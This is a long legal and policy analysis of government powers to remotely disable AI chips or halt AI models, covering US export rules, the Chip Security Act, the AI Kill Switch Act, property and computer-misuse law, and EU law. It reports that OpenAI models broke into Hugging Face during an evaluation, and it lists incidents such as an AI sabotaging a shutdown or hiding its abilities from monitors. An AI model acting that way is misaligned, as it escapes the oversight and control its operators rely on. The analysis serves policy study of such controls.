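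The office did find a mandate elsewhere in the bill. Companies that help produce, sell or transfer the chips but don't need a licence themselves would have to give the Commerce Department information on request. The office expected them to have this information already, so it estimated that the cost would be below the annual threshold for private-sector mandates, which is $214 million in 2026.

This is a classification under a budget law, and it does not settle what the Bureau may lawfully demand. But it suggests that the government has more leverage before a sale, when the maker wants something only the Bureau can give. Once the buyer has the chip, an instruction to install a disabling update is a new duty, and the government needs some authority over the buyer to impose it.

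Suppose that 600,000 of the million chips in the earlier example are in the United States, 250,000 went abroad before the Bureau introduced its condition, and 150,000 went afterwards. The condition would put the mechanism on the last 150,000, or 15% of the total. It would affect the 250,000 only if their owners later needed a licence, for example to pass the chips to another company. It would not affect the 600,000, because they never needed an export licence.

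The cost estimate also indicates the scale of enforcement Congress has in mind. The office expected the Chip Security Act to need ten more employees, at a total cost of $12 million up to 2031. If those ten people had to renew permissions for a million chips every week, each would be responsible for 100,000. A scheme of expiring licences would therefore need a much larger staff or almost complete automation.

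The Bureau can also attach licence conditions only to sales that the law allows. The journalist Eastland reported on 4 December 2026 that the AI Overwatch Act, another pending bill, would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. Smuggled chips would have the mechanism only if smugglers diverted them from lawful shipments on which the Bureau had already required it, and shipments within the United States would be an obvious gap.

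The government has already used export law to make the third demand, though about an AI model rather than chips. Anthropic could obey the June 2026 order on Fable 5 within hours because it controlled access to the model. A similar order to Nvidia about chips in other companies' data centres would achieve much less, since Nvidia says it has no way to disable them.

Some other federal powers are broader but fit the problem less well. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president restrict dealings that involve foreign interests during a declared emergency. The Defense Production Act lets the president direct private production for national defence, and the All Writs Act lets federal courts issue orders in support of cases before them. None of these laws mentions updates that disable chips or code, and a company would probably dispute their use for this purpose, partly on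 constitutional grounds. Even if a court upheld an order against a chip maker, the government would need separate authority to make operators install the update.

### Chips that are already abroad

Chinese companies that could not buy the most advanced chips found they could rent time on them in other countries. The Commerce Department responded with an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency considers public comments. The Bureau released it on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The rule is the clearest case so far of the Bureau using export law to control what owners do with AI chips after a sale.

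The main control is a licence requirement, summarised in the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing to companies based in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the Bureau's measure of computing power.

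That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% of full speed, they would need 386 days to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the possible ceiling on training given by Al Ramiah and colleagues. The rule therefore applies to customers far smaller than those a pause on the largest training runs would target.

The control can also apply after the chips have arrived. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign data centre needs authorisation under the rule if it starts using chips it already has to provide the restricted computing. Nothing has to cross a border, because the Bureau treats the change of use as a transfer within the foreign country, which export law already covers. WilmerHale adds that the requirement applies to anyone who possesses the hardware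 or is responsible for it, even an operator that had no part in importing it.

None of this disables a chip, because an operator without a licence must stop serving the restricted customer but can rent the same machines to somebody else the next day. The effect is much like a cloud provider closing an account, except that the government decides which customers are unacceptable.

The rule may nevertheless give the government a way to make the second demand. A data centre that already provides significant computing to these companies has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if it wants to continue. The Bureau could in principle grant that licence only to operators who installed a licence check on their existing chips, but there is no sign that it plans to. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises data centres to start by reviewing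 who owns or controls their customers and which arrangements need a licence. It gives no advice about firmware.

The pressure on existing operators again comes partly from future sales. According to The Vanguard USA, operators that miss the deadline could face restrictions on later exports to them. That would matter more to a cloud company that buys new chips every year than to an operator that already has all the chips it wants.

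The rule also lets the Bureau attach conditions to more shipments. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whatever their use, because the Bureau thinks these countries present a high risk of diversion. Shipments to companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, subject to monthly reports. The Bureau can also notify individual companies that they need a licence for particular items, which is much quicker than writing a new rule.

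WilmerHale doubts that the Bureau clearly has the authority for all of this. The Bureau had advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend the 2018 law to computing accessed through the cloud, apparently because it thought it needed a change in the law. Congress has not enacted the bill, and the Bureau has gone ahead without it.

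The House has passed that bill. According to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026), it would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to covered equipment where the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. This would give the department clearer legal authority to restrict rentals. As described, the bill would not require anyone to add a disabling mechanism to a chip. The AI Overwatch Act may settle part of the same dispute, since Eastland reports that it also contains provisions against remote access by Chinese AI companies.

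The Bureau also maintains that much of this was already illegal. An October 2023 rule barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China or Macau, but it did not expressly mention rented computing. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that the Bureau now interprets those words as having covered rented computing since 2023, which may surprise data centres that thought they were complying. An agency could similarly try to interpret an old rule as giving it the power to require a disabling update. Owners would have a strong complaint that nobody had told them about this condition when they bought the chips.

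### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act comes closer to regulating the chips themselves. Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced it in the House in May 2025. The first version gave the government a possible route to remote disabling, but a later version largely closed that route.

The US House's *Chip Security Act*, as Huizenga introduced it, would have required location verification within 180 days. Location verification estimates where a chip is, usually from how long signals take to travel between it and servers in known places. A signal in optical fibre covers roughly 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds must be less than about 1,000 kilometres from the server. A slower reply is weak evidence of distance, because congestion could have delayed it.

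Under the same text, the Commerce Department would have had to study further mechanisms, including "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. Disabling or slowing a smuggled chip would fit that description. If the department judged a mechanism appropriate, it would have had to require that mechanism on exported chips within two years of finishing the study. The department could therefore have required a kill switch without asking Congress again, even though Congress would not have ordered one itself.

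This possibility had narrowed by 26 March 2026, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. *Action Alert* (2026), from FDD Action, an advocacy group that supports the bill, lists a clause ensuring that the required mechanisms do not affect how chips function. The committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) describes the bill's purpose as preventing smuggling. In it, the chairman, Brian Mast, says exporters need confidence that chips will not reach the Chinese military.

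Huizenga then offered a more detailed version as an addition to the House's defence bill. The US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 28 June, mentions kill switches by name:

| Subject | As introduced, May 2025 | Amendment of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First requirement | Location verification on every exported chip | A way to check for illegal diversion, such as audits, attestations or location verification |
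| Deadline | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Changing how smuggled chips work | The department must study it | Not on the list of methods to study |
| Later mechanisms | The department must require those it finds appropriate | The department may require them |
| Kill switches | Not mentioned | The Act does not direct the department to require them |
| Chips in the United States | Not mentioned | Outside the requirements |

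In the June version, a company could comply without changing its chips. An exporter could arrange regular inspections at the buyer's data centre, or an American company that controlled the machines could certify that none was missing. The requirements apply to companies that design chips, not to factories that only manufacture them, but they do not require a designer to use its signing key against a customer.

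The clause on kill switches does not necessarily forbid the Commerce Secretary from requiring one. It provides only that nothing in the section "may be construed to direct" the Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside an approved area. Another clause preserves the Commerce Department's other powers under export law, so the department could argue that it may make a kill switch a condition of an ordinary export licence.

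A chip maker would reply that Congress had considered kill switches and chosen not to require them, so the department should not use an older, vaguer power to impose them. Courts might find that persuasive. The drafters could have settled the question with a clause stating that the department "may not require" a kill switch under any law, but they did not include one.

The June text is similarly unclear about mechanisms the department might require later. The department would still have to examine "any other method" it considered appropriate for preventing unauthorised use of chips, and could then require improvements to the tracking system. A determined lawyer might argue that the kill-switch clause does not limit this power, because the text permits the department to require improvements but does not direct it to. But the improvements are supposed to help detect diversion and support compliance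 with export law, and the department would have to stretch those purposes to justify disabling a chip.

Even on the most generous interpretation, new mechanisms would arrive slowly. If the June text became law on 1 January 2027, the first report to Congress would be due by 30 July 2027, the final tracking rule by 1 January 2028, and the first assessment of improvements by 1 January 2029. The department could then take up to two years to require any of those improvements. It could also waive requirements that burdened American competitiveness too much, if it had first found its other export powers insufficient. Chips sold before a new mechanism was required would not have it, and the law would never require it for chips inside the United States.

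The bill now has a good chance of becoming law. The Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that sets defence policy, already included it in November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reports that Tim Scott, the last senator whose approval the bill needed, approved it on 3 December. Her unnamed sources said that the bill had changed minimally, and she describes a requirement for location tracking or inventory monitoring on chips sent abroad. The negotiators had not yet published the final defence bill on 4 December, so the fate of the kill-switch clause was still unclear.

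An industry group that includes Nvidia objected that tracking was untested and possibly infeasible. That objection is weaker now that Nvidia requires foreign neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence. It is still much stronger against remote disabling, which no large chip maker has tried on data-centre chips.

Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, plans a chip-licensing bill that would go further. It would make the first demand directly, and it would also make the third if the government could refuse renewals. It would make the second only if it also required the owners of existing chips to install the check.

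### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would apply to AI systems, not chips. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. The bill would require companies to be able to stop the AI systems they run, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to stop a system.

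The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover a system only if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The operator must also offer the system to others through a hosted service or something similar, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, counting affiliated companies, for the system to be covered. Personal, academic and non-commercial use would be exempt. The department would have to update these definitions every year.

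If an H100 costs $2.50 an hour to rent, $100 million buys 40 million chip-hours. At 40% of full speed, that is about 5.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, nearly six times the training ceiling that Al Ramiah and colleagues mention. If the rental price halved, the same money would buy twice as much computing, so a more powerful system could still fall outside the bill. The text does not specify whether the department should use current prices or those at the time of development. With current prices, a model could stop being covered just because computing had become cheaper.

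The revenue test excludes more systems. A company could spend $1 billion on computing for a new model and remain outside the bill until it had sold $500 million of access in a calendar year. The bill would therefore not apply to many models in their first months, when users and developers know least about how they behave.

Covered companies would have to keep the ability to stop a model from answering requests, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider requiring graduated measures, such as slowing the model, reducing its computing power, disabling one capability, or moving customers to an earlier version. It would have to weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

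Cloud providers and model developers already have most of these tools, so for them the bill would turn an existing ability into a legal duty. A developer that hosts its own models could also meet the second demand easily. It can add the same controls to old and new models because both run on machines it controls or rents.

The company, not the government, would operate the kill switch. Anadolu Agency points out that the bill would give the department no direct access to developers' servers and would create no universal switch. A foreign spy who broke into the department could not use it to turn off a model directly, which is an advantage over schemes in which a regulator holds a signing key. But the department would depend on the company to obey, and would have to check afterwards through audits, operating data or inspections.

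The department could issue an emergency order only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred, and only after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. An incident could be:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with it;
- unintended behaviour that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million of economic damage;
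- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss of control, which means that the system pursued a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

The last category is very broad. It includes a system that disobeys its operator in a context related to critical infrastructure, even if no harm results. An assistant that ignored an instruction while editing a power company's software might qualify. The main protection against overreaction is the requirement that the order be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, so a small fault should lead to a small restriction.

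The definition excludes anything that happens during red-teaming (a deliberate search for a system's weaknesses) or other structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach began in an internal evaluation and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill might therefore not have applied to the incident that prompted it. The text does not end the exclusion when a system escapes the test and attacks somebody else's computers, though one could argue that it should.

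The procedure favours speed over caution. A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. The department would then have five days to decide, and if it did not reply, the request would fail. A mistaken order could therefore keep a service offline for a week if both sides used all their time. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, within 60 days of the order.

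A company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations. A company with the minimum covered revenue earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the maximum fine would consume a year's revenue in 25 days. For a company earning $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, the fine would take less than a sixth of daily revenue. The fine alone might cost such a company less than shutting down its main product. The department could also ask the Attorney General to sue, and open defiance would also hurt a company that depends on government goodwill.

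The bill would do little about copies of a model on other people's machines. It covers only companies that operate their system and offer it through a hosted service or similar mechanism, so a company that only published its weights for download might not be covered. If a company did both, the department could order it to close its own service, but users who had downloaded the weights could keep running the model. The department would have to consider how companies release their weights when it updated the definitions, but it could not recall weights already released.

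The bill is also not designed to stop a company from training a dangerous successor. Its listed powers concern running systems and people's access to them, and a model still in development has no outside users and no revenue. To halt a training run, an authority would need a different power over the company, its cloud provider or its chips.

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the new session begins on 3 January 2027. If it does not, he will have to reintroduce it, but as the fourth-ranking Democrat in a House that his party controls.

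## Legal limits: speech, property and computer-misuse law

Even if Congress clearly authorised updates that disable AI chips or code, an owner, chip maker or software maintainer could challenge one in court. The US Constitution protects speech, property and fair procedure, and a company that disabled its customers' machines might also be liable to them under computer-misuse or contract law. No American court appears to have ruled on an order to disable AI chips or code, so lawyers would have to argue from older disputes about encryption, DVDs, a locked iPhone and unpaid software bills.

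### Source code as speech

A researcher who wanted to keep publishing an open library would argue that source code is speech, because programmers use it to explain methods to each other. The best support for this argument comes from the encryption cases of the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program with a paper about it, but export rules restricted him. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the restriction violated the First Amendment.

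The *Bernstein* ruling is a weak precedent, though. The judges stressed that not all software is expression, according to Global Freedom of Expression's *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999). Camp explains in *Code as Speech* that the court then agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the first decision.

Peter Junger challenged the same export rules in Ohio and lost at first because the trial court did not think encryption source code was expressive enough to deserve protection. Chief Judge Martin, writing for the Sixth Circuit appeals court in 2000, disagreed and called source code "an expressive means for the exchange of information and ideas", as quoted in Linux Today's *Source Code is Protected under the First Amendment*. But he also wrote that national security can outweigh protected speech, and the court sent the case back without deciding whether the export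 rules were constitutional.

The government would rely on Universal v. Corley, a 2001 case in which film studios sued a website owner who had posted code for decrypting DVDs. The appeals court accepted that code is partly expressive, but it upheld an order against posting the code because the law targeted what the code did when run. Such a restriction must serve a substantial government interest and not restrict much more speech than necessary. A restriction that targets ideas usually faces strict scrutiny, a stricter test that requires a compelling interest and very narrow means.

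On this reasoning, a firmware block would be fairly easy to defend, because compiled firmware instructs a chip and almost nobody reads it. An update that halts all computing also does not single out any message. A ban on distributing old versions of PyTorch would be much harder to defend, because researchers read and discuss its source code. The ban would affect students as well as developers of dangerous models, so a court would probably ask why the government had not restricted large training runs instead. A ban on describing a training method in ordinary English would be even harder to defend, because a description has no effect unless someone acts on it.

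### Orders to write and sign code

Somebody also has to write a disabling release, and the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech. In February 2016 a court ordered Apple to help the FBI get into an iPhone used by a dead terrorist, which would have required Apple to write special software and sign it so that the phone would accept it. Apple asked the court to cancel the order, arguing among other things that the government could not compel it to create code. The Media Institute (2016) argued in a supporting brief that the order compelled speech and therefore had to survive strict scrutiny.

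The signature strengthens this argument because a maker signs software to vouch that the software is its own. Nvidia has publicly promised that its chips contain no kill switches, and an order to sign a kill switch would make the company vouch for a feature it has condemned.

The government could answer that the signature is a number for a machine to check, which nobody would mistake for an opinion. Companies already have to write safety labels and recall notices against their wishes. In the iPhone case, the government accused Apple of "publicly repudiating" the order instead of assisting a terrorism investigation, in a motion reproduced in *READ FULL-TEXT Apple Inc Motion To Vacate* (2016). The court never ruled on the speech claim, because the FBI got into the phone with outside help and the government withdrew its request.

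A volunteer maintainer would probably have a better case than a chip maker. Nvidia sells its products, and governments routinely regulate what manufacturers sell. A volunteer who gives a library away is more like the author of a free textbook, and the disabling release would go out under the project's name. Version 3.5, the release in the earlier example, also displays a notice. If the authority dictated its wording, the maintainer would have to publish the government's message in plain English, and the government could not defend the notice as merely functional. The government could reduce the problem by putting its own name on the notice.

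The government would reply that unpaid work can be as dangerous as paid work, and that maintainers could still criticise the order. These arguments may justify some restrictions on what maintainers publish, but they are less convincing as a reason to make them write something new.

Even if the legal test were the same, an order to write the update would be easier to enforce against a company than against a volunteer maintainer. If an engineer at Nvidia refused to write it, the company could assign somebody else, and a court could fine the company until it did. A volunteer could resign, and American courts are very reluctant to force individuals to perform personal services. Ordering the package repository to withdraw old versions would avoid this problem but would still restrict publication.

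### Disabling a chip as a taking of property

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. If officials removed 10,000 chips from a data centre to use in a government laboratory, they would normally have to pay for them, however good their reasons. Owners often lose when they seek compensation for a rule that only limits what they may do with their property. In those cases, courts weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action.

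A disabling update is difficult to classify. The owner keeps the chip, but a processor that cannot compute has little value, and the government has caused that loss by having someone alter the device itself. The owner would argue that this is as intrusive as removing the chip. The government would reply that it had gained neither the chip nor any computing from it, and had only prevented a dangerous use. It could add that buyers know how closely the government regulates AI chips, and that bans on dangerous products have often made existing stock almost worthless without compensation.

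The sums at stake could be large. Suppose a company owns 10,000 H100s that each cost $30,000 to buy and rent for $2.50 an hour. These are round figures for illustration, since prices vary with the contract and the age of the chip. The cluster cost $300 million and can earn $600,000 a day if customers rent every chip around the clock. A one-week halt would cost the owner $4.2 million in lost rent, and a thirty-day halt $18 million. If the chips had a working life of five years and lost value evenly, permanently disabling them after two years would destroy their remaining value of $180 million.

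For the million chips in the earlier example, a one-week halt would cost $420 million at the same prices, while permanently disabling new chips would cost $30 billion. Compensation usually reflects market value or, for a temporary taking, rental value, so it would not cover the profits a developer expected from an unfinished model. But the possibility of a $30 billion bill would still give the government a reason to choose a reversible mechanism.

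The government would have a stronger legal case for a short halt with a fixed end date, imposed in a real emergency. Courts have allowed temporary restrictions while officials study a problem, and they have sometimes denied compensation for property destroyed to prevent an immediate danger. The owner's claim would be stronger if the chips stayed off after the danger had passed. The rollback counter need not make the loss permanent, because the maker can sign a newer release that restores the chip. An update that burned out an essential circuit would be much harder to defend as temporary.

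The strength of an owner's claim also depends on when the chip was sold. Somebody who bought an ordinary chip in 2024 could reasonably expect it to keep working. A buyer who knowingly accepted a chip with expiring licences never had an unconditional right to use it, and would have a weaker claim if the regulator refused renewal for a reason stated in the terms. The holder of a smuggled chip would have the weakest claim, since the government can seize illegally exported goods.

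### Notice and review

The Fifth Amendment also forbids the government from depriving people of property without due process of law. Officials must usually tell owners what they intend to do and why, and let them present their side to a neutral decision-maker. *Self-Help Remedies for Software Vendors* (Gitter, 1993) cites Fuentes v. Shevin, a 1972 case in which the Supreme Court imposed due-process requirements on creditors who used state power to repossess goods. Apple also made a due-process claim in the iPhone case.

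The owner of a disabled cluster might complain that it learned of the order only when its chips stopped working. An earlier hearing could have prevented a mistaken shutdown if the authority had miscopied a serial number or relied on an old sales record. At the prices above, each day spent correcting the mistake would cost the owner of the 10,000 chips $600,000.

The government would answer that advance notice would let its targets disconnect their machines, load spare licences or copy their models elsewhere. Courts accept a hearing after the government acts when an emergency leaves no time for one beforehand, but the hearing must be prompt and give the owner a real chance to reverse the decision. A company could argue that the pending AI Kill Switch Act doesn't meet this standard because the department could reject a request for reconsideration just by not answering, though the company could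 still go to the appeals court.

If chip licences expired, an owner's rights would depend largely on how Congress wrote the renewal rules. If the law entitled every owner who met certain conditions to a new licence, a qualifying owner who was refused one could demand reasons and a hearing, because the refusal would take away something the law had promised. If officials had full discretion over renewals, the owner would have a weaker claim under the licensing law, but might still have a claim based on owning the disabled chip.

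### Authorisation under computer-misuse law

A company that disables its customers' machines could be committing a crime. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, covers anyone who knowingly transmits code or a command and thereby "intentionally causes damage without authorization" to a protected computer. Damage includes making a system unavailable, and almost any computer connected to the internet is protected. Victims can sue, and the penalties rise to life imprisonment if intentional damage to a computer causes a death, according to the Congressional Research Service. A disabling update would plainly cause damage, so the maker's defence would depend on authorisation.

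Customers have already tried to use the Act against a software company. Trading Secrets' *New Jersey Federal Court Rules That Allegation of Time Bomb in Software* (2009) describes how the law firm Kalow & Springnut sued Commence Corp. The firm alleged that Commence had hidden a "time bomb" in its office software, meaning code that makes a program stop working after a certain period. It argued that software does not wear out, so a program that stops working on an unchanged computer must have been built to stop. Commence replied that a programming error could explain the failure, but the judge found the allegation plausible enough to let the case continue.

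That decision did not establish that Commence had broken the law. ABA Journal's *Judge Refuses Class Action Status for Suit Claiming ‘Time Bomb’* reports that the firm also failed to make the case a class action for other customers. The firm's own loss was modest, at $15,000 for replacement software. The owner of a large cluster could afford a much longer lawsuit, and a maker that had announced a disabling update could not blame a programming error.

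A government order might supply the authorisation. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Act does not apply to "otherwise permissible" law-enforcement activities. This exception creates no new powers, so officials would still need another law that allowed them to disable a chip. The exception also concerns the activities of government agencies, so a chip maker would have to show that it had acted for one. If a court later found the order invalid, the maker's protection would be uncertain. Congress could settle these doubts by granting immunity to companies and maintainers that obey an order in good faith. A volunteer who published a disabling release before receiving any order would take a greater risk.

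The maker could also claim that the owner had consented. Gitter describes a 1991 case in which two agricultural dealers leased computers and software, stopped paying, and sued after the supplier deactivated the software. The court found that the contract had authorised the supplier's access. A chip maker could write a similar term into future contracts, but an ordinary term permitting updates would probably not be enough, because buyers expect updates to repair their machines. Somebody who bought the chip second-hand may not have agreed to the maker's terms.

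The maker also could not safely obtain consent by disguising the update as a security fix. Gitter mentions a nineteenth-century court that accepted a repossession by creditors who entered a home by posing as piano tuners. But he explains that the law bars such deception when the state is involved, as it would be if the government had ordered the update. An honest description would make installation much better evidence of consent, but it would also persuade most owners not to install the update.

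### The dispute over electronic self-help

Software companies and their customers have argued about remote disabling since at least 1990. When a vendor disables software to enforce its rights without going to court, lawyers call it electronic self-help. In October 1990, the cosmetics company Revlon was dissatisfied with a warehouse program from the software company Logisticon and had withheld part of the payment. Logisticon disabled the program through its telephone connection to Revlon's computers. According to Gitter, this closed two distribution centres for three days and delayed $20 million of deliveries.

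Time's *No Payment, No Lipstick* put the disputed bill at $180,000 and reported Revlon's claim that up to $60 million of goods could not leave its warehouses. Even $20 million is more than 100 times the bill. The companies settled out of court, so no judge decided whether Logisticon had acted lawfully.

The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA) was an attempt to set rules for such cases. It is a model law on software contracts that a national body of lawyers, judges and academics wrote for the states to adopt. Only Virginia and Maryland had adopted it by 2002, according to the drafters' announcement, *Amendments to UCITA approved*. The original version allowed self-help if the customer had agreed to it and received fifteen days' notice, as Wiggin and Dana's *The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act* explains. A paper from ACC, an association of company lawyers, objected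 that a customer might not have time to find a lawyer and get a court hearing.

Virginia and Maryland both imposed stricter conditions. Code of Virginia's *Limitations on electronic self-help* requires the customer to accept the self-help term separately from the licence as a whole. The 2005 version of Maryland Commercial Law also required the vendor to give the customer a chance to fix the breach first.

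| Version of the rule | Minimum notice | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Original model act | 15 days | Customer must agree; courts can review |
| Maryland, 2005 | 30 days | Separate agreement and a chance to correct the breach; banned for mass-market products |
| Virginia, 2026 | 45 days | Separate agreement; banned for mass-market products |
| Model act after 2002 | None, since the remedy is banned | Vendor must go to court over a breach |

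Opponents thought the 2002 ban was too narrow. The Associated Press (2002) reported that Microsoft had already used an update to sabotage copies of Office that it believed were illegal, which is an early example of a disabling update.

UCITA could apply to a chip's firmware where Virginia or Maryland law governs the contract. Kaner, in *The UCITA Amendments*, quotes a clause that covers programs sold inside a computer or peripheral. The self-help rules concern vendors who act after a customer's breach, so they would not directly prevent a government order. But they would stop a chip maker from using an alleged breach to quickly carry out the government's wishes. The rules' 45-day wait would be too long for an authority that wanted a million chips disabled within a week.

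The law is more permissive of software that expires on its own. The Code of Virginia's *Electronic regulation of performance* allows a vendor to include a restraint that ends use after an agreed period, and the vendor is not liable for resulting losses. The restraint must not block customers from their own data, and the vendor cannot use it as a remedy for breach. Expiring chip licences could fit this rule if the buyer had agreed to them, which gives the renewal design a legal advantage over the command design as well as a technical one. The rule would not help a maker add an expiry date to firmware it had already sold without one.

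Lenders have a broader right over hardware. If a borrower defaults, Maryland Commercial Law allows a lender to "render equipment unusable" without going to court, as long as the lender does not breach the peace. A lender that financed a cluster might therefore be able to lawfully use a kill switch that it controlled itself. The government could not use this right to disable the hardware of an owner who had kept up with the payments.

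### Who would pay for the harm

Suppose a hospital rents some of the 10,000 chips to analyse scans, and a disabling update delays its patients' treatment. The hospital could sue the cloud company, which could then sue the chip maker, and both companies would blame the government's order. Contracts often exclude liability for indirect losses such as lost business, so the hospital might recover little more than its rent.

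Commercial law also gives companies a possible defence. The model act excuses a party from performing a contract if complying in good faith with a government order made performance impracticable, even if a court later finds the order invalid. This defence fits a cloud company that stops a service better than it fits a chip maker, which delivered the chip long ago and has now damaged it.

A company that disabled software on its own initiative would have less protection. Virginia forbids electronic self-help if the vendor has reason to know that it will cause substantial harm to public health or safety. If the vendor does so anyway, customers can recover indirect losses even when the licence excludes them. Gitter explains that the older law on repossession denied such damages because debtors had brought the losses on themselves by failing to pay. That reasoning does not apply to owners caught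 in a general halt, because they did not bring the losses on themselves.

The law would treat a faulty update very differently from a deliberate one. If the update caused harm by accident, the hospital would have to rely mainly on contract and negligence law, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does not allow lawsuits over the negligent design of software or firmware.

Suing the government would be difficult too. Federal law allows some claims for officials' negligence but excludes their discretionary policy decisions, which would probably include an order to halt AI chips. The cluster's owner might still have a claim for the taking of its property, but the hospital only rented computing and would struggle to show that the government took anything from it. Unless Congress created a compensation fund, customers would probably bear much of the loss.

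## The law in the European Union, the United Kingdom and China

In the earlier example, 400,000 of the million chips are outside the United States, so other countries' laws would also affect an American order to disable them. European, British and Chinese authorities can make companies change or withdraw certain products, but their legislators did not write these powers with disabling AI chips in mind.

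### Security updates under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires manufacturers to supply updates that fix security flaws, normally for at least five years. The act covers nearly all hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network, including components sold separately, so it should cover AI chips. Where automatic security updates are appropriate, products must install them by default, but users must have an easy way to postpone them or opt out.

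The rule on automatic updates largely does not apply to data-centre chips. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, exclude components meant mainly for use in other products. They also exclude products for professional networks, where an automatic update could interrupt operations. An AI chip in a server fits both descriptions. Its maker must still offer fixes without delay, but the operator decides whether to install them.

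Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report severe security incidents and any flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, even in products they sold years ago. The other requirements will not apply to products sold before 11 December 2027 unless somebody substantially modifies them after that date.

A duty to ship security fixes does not require makers to ship a disabling update. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and an H100 that trains a dangerous model for its owner is working as designed and has no such weakness. Where technically feasible, makers must also provide security updates separately from updates that change a product's functions, so a maker would have trouble justifying bundling a restriction with security fixes.

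A disabling update could also break the Act, which requires products to protect their programs and settings against changes the user has not authorised and to keep their essential functions available. A chip that shuts down on its maker's command against the owner's wishes seems to violate both requirements. The maker could reply that these requirements are aimed at attackers, that they depend on an assessment of the product's risks, or that the buyer authorised the command in the contract. Expiring licences would be easier to defend if the buyer had agreed to them, since the recitals allow for some software that stops working when a subscription ends.

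The maximum fine for breaking the essential requirements is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a chip maker with €200 billion in sales, that would be €5 billion. The requirements might also cover older chips, because an update that changes a product's intended purpose counts as a substantial modification. A disabling update released in 2028 might therefore bring a chip sold in 2024 under the requirements that the update breaks.

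Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, national authorities can require the maker of a product that presents a significant cybersecurity risk to correct it, withdraw it from sale or recall it. In exceptional cases, the European Commission can do the same for the whole EU. In a recall, users are asked to return the product, but it is not disabled remotely. A corrective measure could be an update, but the risk must come from a security incident, and a company does not cause one by training a model on its own chips.

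Authorities can more easily use these powers against a kill switch than to create one. When they judge a product's risk, they must consider non-technical factors, and the recitals mention the laws of the maker's home country and that country's government links to the company. A European authority could therefore object to a chip that the US government can turn off, even if the mechanism is technically secure. Tamper-resistant processors also need an outside assessment or a European security certificate before sale. This requirement might apply to the guarantee processor in the flexHEG design.

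The EU could change this by passing another law. A single member state has less freedom, because it cannot add its own cybersecurity requirements for products on the EU market in matters the Act already covers. But it could try to justify a kill switch on grounds of national security, which the Act leaves to member states.

### Open-source projects

The Act places much lighter duties on open-source software stewards, which are organisations that support open-source software without selling it. These probably include the foundations behind large AI libraries. A steward must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities on request, and report exploited flaws to the extent that it is involved in development. If a steward fails in these duties, authorities can require it to correct the failure but cannot fine it.

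The Act places no duties on volunteers who contribute code to projects they are not responsible for. Publishing a library without making money from it does not count as a commercial activity, so its maintainers are not legally manufacturers. Nothing in the Act would oblige anyone to write the disabling version 3.5 from the earlier example, even if a European authority wanted it.

### Withdrawing a model under the AI Act

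The EU's separate AI Act gives the Commission a more direct power over models. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task, take any of three kinds of measure:

- comply with its duties under the Act;
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk in the EU;
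- restrict the model's supply, withdraw it or recall it.

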